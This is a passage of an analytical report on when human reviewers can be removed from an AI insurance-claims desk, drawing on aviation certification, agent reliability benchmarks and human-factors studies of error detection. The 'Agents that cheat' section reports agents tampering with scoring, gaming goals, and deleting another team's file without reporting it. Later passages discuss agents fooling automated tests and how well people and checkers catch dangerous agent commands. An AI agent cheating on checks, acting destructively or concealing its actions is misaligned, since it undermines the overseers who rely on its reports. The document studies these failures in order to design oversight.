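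Simulation supplies most of the remaining evidence. Under *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022), a rule from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the average chance of touching down less than 60 metres past the start of the runway should be about one in a million. The manufacturer simulates landings with realistic variation in wind, weight and other conditions. It then repeats the simulations with one condition held at its worst value, for which the rule accepts a chance ten times higher. Finally, it typically flies about 100 real landings to check the simulation.

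A hundred successful landings alone would show only that the failure rate is below 3%. But each touchdown point also shows how close the aircraft came to the limit. If touchdown points followed a bell curve, aircraft would cross a limit 4.75 standard deviations from the average once in a million landings. A hundred landings are enough to estimate the average and the spread fairly well, but they provide little evidence about whether the rarest landings follow the same curve. For that, the manufacturer has to rely on its model of the wind.

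EASA's *CS-AWO Issue 2* requires automatic landing to be at least as safe as manual landing. Manufacturers can't lower the calculated risk by counting how rarely pilots use the system, so if the autopilot makes one landing in ten, its maker can't report a tenth of the risk. An insurer following this rule would report the error rate only for claims the machine settled alone.

This history is good evidence that the need to prove reliability can delay automation long after a system has matched human skill. The authorities waited 14 years after the first demonstration and about five after Charnley's comparison with pilots. But the pilot stayed in the cockpit and could abandon the landing, so the regulators were approving a supervised machine. Cost also led the VC10's operators to cut back their use of automatic landing in 1974, although the system had already made thousands of landings.

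### Why the same evidence is weaker for AI

The automatic landing systems of the early 2000s were basically the same as the one the British unit flew in 1950, so evidence about them could build up for decades. An AI supplier may replace its model several times a year, and each replacement is strictly a new system with no record. If the model at the claims desk changes every three months, the insurer sees at most 30,000 claims between changes and can never show an error rate below one in 10,000. It can save some work by running the old and new models on the same claims and having people check only those where the answers differ. The new model's error rate can't exceed the old one's by more than the share of claims on which they disagree.

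Test results become weaker evidence when the inputs change, even if the model stays the same. The rule of three assumes that future cases come from the same mixture as the tested ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* lists changes that don't alter an input's meaning but can still make an AI agent fail, such as a new date format, reordered data fields or a renamed setting in a tool that the agent uses. An insurer's claims system might face such a change overnight if a large veterinary chain redesigned its invoices. Aviation authorities write the tested conditions into the approval, so a landing system has a wind limit. An insurer could similarly let its system settle only the kinds of invoice it was tested on. Even within those limits, claimants can learn which invoices the system wrongly pays and send more of them.

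Simulation also helps less with claims. Engineers can use tested models of how wind moves an aircraft, but nobody has a comparable model of how customers photograph and describe their claims. A payout decision also usually counts as either right or wrong, so a correct one doesn't show how close it came to being wrong. The system's stated confidence could be used to estimate that, but in Ahuja's tests it was almost useless for some kinds of work.

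The insurer learns the error rate mostly from reviewers' corrections, so removing the reviewers takes away its main way of measuring errors. Part of the measurement is lost earlier, when reviewers start to see only the claims the system flags as doubtful. Nobody then measures the error rate on the claims the system settles alone.

### Sample audits

Sample audits restore the measurement without the full cost of review, because the number of claims people need to check depends on the threshold and very little on how many claims the desk handles.

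Suppose the insurer wants to show each month that the error rate is below 0.5%. Auditing 600 claims at $2 each costs $1,200, compared with $20,000 for checking all 10,000. But even if the true error rate is 0.1%, the auditors will find an error in 45% of months, causing frequent false alarms. If the insurer instead audits 2,100 claims a month for $4,200 and allows up to five errors, a system with a 0.1% error rate passes 98% of the time, while one with a 0.5% error rate still passes only 5% of the time.

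These numbers are right only if the auditors notice every error in the claims they read. If they notice 80%, the sample has to grow to about 2,630. If they notice only 13.6%, it has to grow to about 15,500, which is more claims than the desk receives. Reviewers who miss too many errors to be worth paying for before a payment are also poor auditors after it. The insurer can test its auditors by slipping claims with known errors into the sample.

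Random samples also provide little evidence about small groups. If 5% of claims come with handwritten invoices, a sample of 2,100 contains about 105 of them, and finding no errors in those 105 shows only that the error rate is below about 3%. Showing a rate below 0.5% for handwritten invoices alone would take at least 600 of them, and the desk receives 500 a month. The insurer can combine several months of these claims if the model has not changed, or keep checking every claim with a handwritten invoice.

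Software can check every case, but it finds only the kinds of failure that people have defined for it. At the FAA's *Third Human Factors Workshop on Aviation* (1981), Derek Ruben of the British Civil Aviation Authority described a programme that recorded flight data from about 160 airliners. Computers scanned about 70% of 175,000 flights a year for roughly 100 defined events, such as flying too slowly on approach, and sent about 150 serious alerts a month to pilots and engineers for review. One TriStar dived steeply with its throttles closed and then climbed rapidly, but the computer flagged nothing because the aircraft stayed just inside every limit. Ruben thought a person looking at the trace would have noticed.

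The authority also used these recordings to make approval conditional. It certified Concorde on the assumption that crews would hold their approach speed more precisely than on other aircraft, and it required recordings from service to check this. An insurer could similarly remove its handlers, then bring them back if the audits showed more errors than it had assumed.

Audits also lower the break-even error rate. The 0.5% figure assumed that the insurer would spend nothing more on checking once it dropped full review. If it must spend $4,200 a month on audits, dropping full review pays only below about 0.4%. Showing that the error rate is that low takes a larger and more expensive sample, which lowers the break-even rate again. The calculation settles at an error rate of about 0.35% and an audit of about 3,000 claims a month. A desk with 1,000 claims a month could not audit that many, so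 a small insurer may have to keep its handlers while a large one with the same system lets them go.

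## Laboratory measurements of AI agents

A claims desk normally handles each invoice once, so its records can't show whether the AI system would have paid the same invoice on a second try. In a laboratory, researchers can run the same task many times, reword the request or break a tool on purpose, and see what changes.

### How the Princeton study measures reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser and his co-authors at Princeton, tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and late 2025. The newest were GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, so the results are about a year behind current models. A version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, covers 15 models and reaches the same conclusion.

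The Princeton team tested the models as agents on two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, where the agent can issue refunds or change bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26.

Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail at random 20% of the time and changed the format of the tools' data. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, and a language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules. The team calculated twelve measures from these runs:

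| Dimension | What the measures compare |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Success or failure across repeated runs; the mix of actions; the order of actions; cost and time |
| Robustness | Accuracy after tool failures, after format changes and after rewording, each as a share of normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Stated confidence against actual success (calibration); confidence on right answers against confidence on wrong ones (discrimination); a score combining both |
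| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation; severity of the violations |

Suppose two agents each handle ten insurance claims five times and get 40 of the 50 runs right. The first gets the same eight claims right every time, so its *outcome consistency* is perfect. The second gets every claim right four times out of five, so its consistency is as low as the scale allows. If a claim counts as solved when any of the five runs succeeds, the first agent scores 80% and the second 100%. If all five must succeed, the first still scores 80% and the second scores zero. Although the second agent has the higher score when one success is enough, the first is the one an insurer could let handle the eight claims it always gets right without supervision.

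The formula for outcome consistency divides the variance of a task's outcomes by the largest variance possible at that success rate, and subtracts the result from 1. When every outcome is either a success or a failure, a task scores 1 if all its runs agree and 0 if they don't, so a claim the agent always gets wrong scores 1. The measure also depends on accuracy more than the researchers intend. If an agent had an 80% chance of success on every task, five runs of the same task would all agree on 33% of tasks, compared with 77% if it had a 95% chance.

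An agent has good *calibration* if its stated confidence matches its success rate. If it states 90% confidence in each of 100 claims and gets 80 right, it is overconfident by ten points. If it states 80% each time and gets 80 right, it is perfectly calibrated, but a handler still can't tell from its confidence which claims to check. That requires good *discrimination*, meaning that the agent's stated confidence is usually higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

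### What the study found

Accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA over 18 months of model releases. Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended. Outcome consistency remained low for all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones from the same family. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs vary more.

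Agents handled failing tools and changed data formats well but often failed when the same request was worded differently. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, meaning how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, improved on τ-bench but mostly got worse on GAIA. For open-ended work, it may therefore have become harder to identify which cases to send to people, even as the systems became more accurate. The best recent models broke far fewer rules than older ones. Their most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, the error that would worry an insurer most.

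The gap between accuracy and reliability depends on how the researchers weighted the overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Outcome consistency makes up only one-ninth of the score. Another two-ninths come from the tests with failing tools and changed formats, where most models already scored near the maximum. Two more ninths measure whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time, which an insurer may not care about if the payout is right. A different weighting could have shown faster or slower progress, but outcome consistency would be low under any weighting.

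### METR's time horizon at different success rates

METR measures a model's time horizon with a set of tasks, mostly in software. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people first do the tasks to show how long each one takes. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to its chance of success as tasks get longer. The headline figure is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and METR also reports the length at which it crosses 80%.

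A model may always succeed on some tasks near its 50% horizon and always fail on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The 50% horizon is the easiest to measure, because tasks near it produce plenty of both successes and failures and a few faulty tasks hardly change it. METR gives no 99% horizon, partly because measuring one would take many more tasks, which would have to be very short. Faulty tasks would also distort it far more. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

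A hypothetical model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of four hours. If the curve relating success to task length keeps its shape, the model reaches 98% success only on tasks of about 20 minutes or less, and 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. A METR author gave 98% as the success rate that some reliability-critical tasks need. For those tasks, the model's useful range is about a fiftieth of its 50% horizon.

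METR expects time horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. If so, reliable performance would lag peak skill by a fixed time. At one doubling every 3.6 months, successors to the hypothetical model would reach 98% success on 16-hour tasks about 20 months later. But the two trends are weak evidence for this because both come from the same two-parameter curve, whose upper end is not fitted separately, as METR's author acknowledges.

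In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Within that range, giving a system shorter tasks would hardly make it more reliable, so a simple curve may badly misjudge the task length at which a system reaches 98% reliability.

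*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 update, estimates time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The estimates for long tasks are the least certain. In an earlier version of the test, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over 20 hours.

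### Peak skill and dependable work in late 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents do on tasks that the company's own researchers handed to them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

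Success depended more on the kind of work than on its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Even a 79% success rate means about one failure in five, far above any break-even error rate in the claims examples. If a task counts as a success whenever nobody steps in, unnoticed errors count as successes and the true failure rates are higher.

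These figures partly contradict the Princeton finding of slow progress, since success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better models may not explain the whole rise.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these results with METR's. He calculates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. His numbers imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI. This is plausible, since an S-shaped curve through the midpoints of OpenAI's two October ranges crosses 80% at about 16 minutes.

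The comparison depends on Naam's own extrapolation, not on METR's measurements at 80%. Naam considers the objection that some of the tasks may have been impossible. There are also good reasons for the two to differ. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR found that agents did much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

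Epoch AI, a research organization, gave six models real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

METR's November update also included tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful. The newest models were "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Peak skill on these tasks is also improving, but from a much lower level than in coding.

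### Agents that cheat

An agent that cheats can produce a result that looks like success, so people may not know to take over as they could after an open failure. The security company Gray Swan publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, including the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and did not report it.

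OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%, Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. The two Google models differ almost eightfold, so an insurer can change this risk a great deal by switching models, even within one supplier's range. Because Gray Swan built its scenarios to detect cheating, the rates are probably higher than in routine claims work. They are more useful for ranking models than for predicting how often one would cheat at a particular claims desk.

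### Retries and automatic checks

Benchmarks usually score a single attempt, but a firm can make an inconsistent system much more dependable by letting it try again or by comparing several attempts. Suppose an insurer's agent has an 80% chance of getting any claim right and its errors are independent. If the agent processes each claim five times and the insurer uses the majority answer, 94% of the answers are right. If the insurer instead runs each claim twice and sends disagreements to a handler, the handler sees 32% of the claims, and at most 4% of all claims are wrong without anyone noticing.

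Repeated runs don't fix consistent errors. If the agent gets the same fifth of claims wrong every time, five runs give the same wrong answers at five times the cost. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, retries could at best have raised GPT-5's success from about half to two-thirds, because it never solved the remaining third. The low outcome consistency in the Princeton study is therefore less of an obstacle where a firm can afford repeated runs and compares them before anything takes effect, since an agent can't simply start again after it has issued a refund.

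Retries also need a check that detects wrong answers. If an automatic test catches 90% of wrong answers and never rejects a right one, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time and retries until it passes will get about 2.4% of claims wrong. That is much lower than the 20% error rate of a single unchecked attempt, but nearly five times the 0.5% break-even rate.

On a task the agent can't do, each retry raises the chance that a wrong answer passes the test. With a 10% chance of passing per wrong attempt, that chance is 27% after three attempts and 65% after ten. Limiting retries and sending the remaining cases to a person avoids most of this risk. But the calculation assumes that the agent doesn't try to fool the test, and Gray Swan's results show that some models often do.

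### People's own success rates

A 46% success rate is little help in deciding whether to remove a person without knowing how often people succeed at the same tasks. Some research tasks fail no matter who attempts them. METR's horizon includes a human comparison, but it uses only the times from people's successful attempts. METR left out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's difficulty.

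*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis by a pseudonymous writer, found that counting those failures raises the models' horizons by 28–47% but changes the doubling time by less than 10%. The standard figures may therefore understate how well models perform relative to people while still giving a roughly accurate rate of improvement. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues also found that, on coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people tested.

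The insurance adjusters whose payouts for identical claims differed by a median of 43% would probably do badly on a test of outcome consistency. An insurer that expects its system to give the same answer every time may therefore keep its human reviewers longer than one that compares the system with the people it would replace.

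## Experiments on how well human reviewers catch errors

Experimenters plant errors and measure the share that reviewers catch. The lower that share, the higher the AI error rate at which review stops being worthwhile.

### Watching for rare events

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he had people watch a simulated radar display for two hours. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly. Many later experiments found the same pattern.

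The watchers could usually still tell a signal from noise as well as before, but they had become less willing to report one, probably because they had learned that signals were rare and so demanded stronger evidence. Similarly, a claims handler who has approved 300 correct payouts in a row may stop the next one only if it contains an obvious mistake.

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even with unlimited time to look. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate in their artificial baggage-screening task was about four times as high when 1% of the images contained a target as when 50% did. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a game in which players screen luggage. Players found 92% of the banned items that appeared more than 1% of the time but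 only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

Like gamers and students, who have little at stake, experts doing their real jobs miss more when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Only about 1% of all the scans they read showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read the 100 added cases in one sitting, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. The two settings differed in more than rarity, but low motivation is an unlikely explanation because the radiologists did worse when they believed real patients depended on them.

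*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that many misses happen because people answer too fast, and that these disappear when people can correct their last response. An undo button might help reviewers at a claims desk. Slips from answering too fast are less likely to explain the radiologists' misses, since the radiologists had to file a report on each scan.

### Watching a machine that usually works

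Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested people who supervise automation while doing other work. In a simple flight simulation, 24 adults steered with a joystick and managed fuel while software watched four gauges. There were 16 faults every ten minutes. The software detected and fixed most of them, and the participants had to catch the rest. In one group, the software always caught 14 of the 16 faults for half the participants and 9 for the other half. In the second group, it alternated between 14 and 9 every ten minutes.

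People whose software alternated in reliability soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, while those whose software had constant reliability caught far fewer. When the software stopped working for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but never caught up. Within that group, it made no significant difference how reliable the software was. This is evidence against the idea that people supervise a better system less well, at least for systems that miss between an eighth and nearly half of all faults. The researchers suspected that complacency could also be a problem at 99% reliability, but they did not test it.

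*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), a follow-up with 40 people, found that the gap between the groups appeared after about 20 minutes. The gap disappeared when people only had to monitor the gauges, and they then caught faults very efficiently. An insurer might therefore get better checking from handlers who only check than from those who also answer the phone. This is unlikely to be a complete remedy, because Mackworth's watchers also had only one task and still got worse.

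### When the AI's advice is wrong

A reviewer who sees an AI's answer before forming an opinion may miss an error because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks, and showed them ratings they believed came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

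| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists caught fewer than half of the errors, if an error counts as caught when the radiologist gives the right rating despite a wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, cautions that the system was simulated and that the figures cannot be applied directly to practice. A system that is wrong 30% of the time should also make readers suspicious, and the studies of rare targets suggest that they would catch even fewer errors from a more accurate system.

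*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in ChatGPT's advice on three of the six cases. These doctors chose the right diagnosis 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for doctors with unaltered advice. If both groups did equally well on the other three cases, the doctors given planted errors were right on about 62% of the cases with errors. That figure probably overstates how often they caught the errors, because only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, and the rest never saw its advice.

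### Approving an AI agent's commands

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the developer to approve commands first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced that an automated checker would replace most of these requests by default, and included an experiment comparing the checker with people.

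A research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they knew was a coding study, though they did not know which behaviour it measured. They worked in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. The testers stopped the command 143 times, or 13.6%, and the automated checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The checker blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and people stopped six that the checker had allowed. The other combinations follow from these totals:

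| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People stopped about 15% of the commands that the checker also blocked but only 5% of those it missed. If both the checker and a person had reviewed every command, together they would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than the checker alone. A person who reviews what an automated checker has already passed may therefore add much less than their overall catch rate suggests.

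Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the checker's rate stayed the same. At the claims desk, where a check costs $2 and an error costs $500, a drop from 17% to 5% would raise the break-even error rate from 2.4% to 8%. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points in a session. If testers who clicked through requests quickly were more likely to reach 50, part of the drop reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

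Anthropic ran the study to support a product change, and it benefits when customers let its agent work for longer without interruption. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. But a dangerous command is probably much rarer in ordinary work than one per session, and the radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues missed a larger share of cancers when they were rare, even though they believed the patients were real. The catch rate in ordinary work could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%. The comparison with the checker is also incomplete, because Anthropic does not report how often the checker raised false alarms, and a checker that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

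A small study gives little support for the possibility that people do better when they review an agent's finished work instead of single commands. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 people use an agent that operates a web browser and keeps a log of its steps. When the task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant ordering a pizza believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to the cart, when there were only two.

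The researchers then designed a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. In the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

### People plus AI against either alone

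Reviewers can also turn right answers into wrong ones, which a catch rate doesn't measure. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences in Hedges' g, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. People with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone when people were better than the AI, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

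In one experiment, an AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for people with the AI. The AI was also 73% accurate at classifying birds, but people alone reached 81% and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

For every 100 hotel reviews, people therefore changed at least four more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. This can matter a great deal at a claims desk, where nearly all of the system's decisions are right. If a handler catches 80% of errors but also wrongly changes one in 100 correct decisions, and each wrong change costs the same $500 as a missed error, the break-even error rate rises from 0.5% to about 1.7%.

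Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 review for generative AI, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination was 0.35 worse than the better of the two. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so individual entries may contain errors. A large overall error is less likely because the results are similar to those from 2024.

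In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly gave some of 50 doctors access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with the model had a median score of 76% and those without it had 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

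These results support removing reviewers once a system outperforms them, but only where a person sees the AI's output and then makes the final decision, as in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis. A handler who can only send a doubtful claim to a colleague has fewer chances to change a correct answer to a wrong one. The experiments also usually measure average performance, so a reviewer who makes many small mistakes but prevents one disaster could look worse than no reviewer.

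### Ways to raise the catch rate

If people miss errors because errors are rare, showing them more errors should help. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, where only 10% of the displays contained a T. Some students saw 50 extra displays with a T scattered among 250 real ones, and the researchers told them afterwards where the T was. Others saw a block of 50 extra displays, half with a T, in the middle of the real ones. Both methods raised the share of real Ts that the students found, without a significant rise in false alarms.

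Further experiments showed that the extra displays worked mainly because students came to expect more targets, and that the displays did little to help them find targets of a different shape. If an insurer planted duplicate invoices among its claims, its handlers might therefore get better at spotting duplicates but not at spotting treatments the policy excludes.

Many countries require a similar method in airport security, where software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. At a claims desk with 10,000 claims a month, planting 500 errors would cost $1,000 in checking time, which the desk would recover if handlers caught two more real errors a month. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases in breast screening did not lead to more cancers being found than having two people read each scan.

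Other remedies have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including having searchers work in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and those also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues report that showing searchers which parts of the image they had not yet looked at did not help either.

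In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend building deliberate pauses into AI agents and rotating the people who oversee them. Experiments on forced delay suggest that pauses will do little if they only slow people down. Rotation has better support, since people get worse at monitoring the longer they do it. But if a rested reviewer in Anthropic's experiment stopped 17% of dangerous commands, even perfect rotation would let about five in six through.

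Feedback on outcomes may help more. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the experiments in the 2024 review and found that people and AI did better together when people received both AI explanations and feedback on outcomes. This is a correlation across experiments that differed in many other ways. Such feedback would be hard to provide at a claims desk, because an insurer seldom finds out that it has paid too much.

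Dividing the work is another option. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. If the AI reads the invoice and a person judges whether the policy covers the treatment, the person isn't reacting to a finished answer. But the person then does part of the work instead of checking it, so the insurer saves less.

### What happens as the system improves

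If reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, the value of review falls faster than the error rate. Mitroff and Biggs found a roughly logarithmic relation between how often an item appeared and how often players found it. The table applies a logarithmic relation to the claims desk, using invented numbers. Handlers catch 80% of errors when the system gets 8% of claims wrong, and that share falls by 15 percentage points each time the error rate halves.

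| System's error rate | Share of errors caught | Average loss prevented per claim | Wrong decisions that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 80% | $32.00 | 1.6% |
| 4% | 65% | $13.00 | 1.4% |
| 2% | 50% | $5.00 | 1.0% |
| 1% | 35% | $1.75 | 0.65% |
| 0.5% | 20% | $0.50 | 0.4% |

When the system's error rate falls eightfold, from 8% to 1%, the share of wrong decisions that take effect falls only about two and a half times. The $2 check costs more than it saves once the error rate drops below about 1.1%, which is twice the threshold for handlers who always catch 80% of errors. An insurer that minimizes its costs would therefore remove its handlers at an error rate where handlers who always caught 80% would still be worth keeping.

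The evidence for such a steep decline comes mostly from visual search, which is a different task from comparing an invoice with a policy. The experiment in which the software's reliability stayed constant found no difference between a system that missed an eighth of the faults and one that missed nearly half. None of these experiments followed the same reviewers as a system improved.

A declining catch rate is also hard to notice, because the system appears more accurate when reviewers find fewer errors. Suppose an insurer's claims handlers correct 35 errors in a month of 10,000 claims. If the insurer believes they catch 80% of errors, it will conclude that the system made about 44, an error rate of 0.44%, and that it can drop the check. If they really catch 35%, the system made 100 errors and its error rate is 1%. The insurer could find out which catch rate is right by planting known errors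 among the claims.

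## Skill decay among people who supervise automation

Most experiments on reviewers last a few hours, but a claims handler may supervise the same system for years and lose the ability to judge claims without it. This *skill decay* affects the decision to remove handlers because it can lower their catch rate and so the value of their checking. It also affects whether an insurer can reverse that decision, since bringing handlers back after a bad audit works only if they can still do the job.

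### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the problem in chemical plants and on flight decks. Engineers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can, which leaves operators with an arbitrary set of tasks that the engineers couldn't work out how to automate. The operators must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Bainbridge argued that automation makes it nearly impossible for operators to notice failures or judge the computer's decisions. People are poor at watching for rare events, so an alarm has to do the watching, and then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. And if engineers installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has no good way to tell which of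 its decisions are wrong.

Taking over an automated process requires skills that monitoring it doesn't exercise. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, but after years of only monitoring may overshoot and have to correct, as an inexperienced operator does. Operators also take over mainly when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, which someone who takes over suddenly can't do.

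Supervisors who have only worked with automation may be less skilled than those who first ran the process by hand. People learn how to run a plant by doing it and seeing the results, and they recall that knowledge well only if they use it often. The supervisors of 1983 had learned by running plants manually. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants depended on those skills, which later operators could not be expected to have. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

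Some of this applies less to office work, where a claims handler can spend an afternoon on a difficult invoice. Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when they had time. But the handler still needs to know what a correct payout looks like, and can lose that knowledge by approving payouts without ever working one out.

### What pilots forget

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots, averaging almost 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, which shows the pilot what control inputs to make, switched off. Their hand-flying was still mostly sound. During arrival and approach, they did not make significantly more errors with the automation off than with it on.

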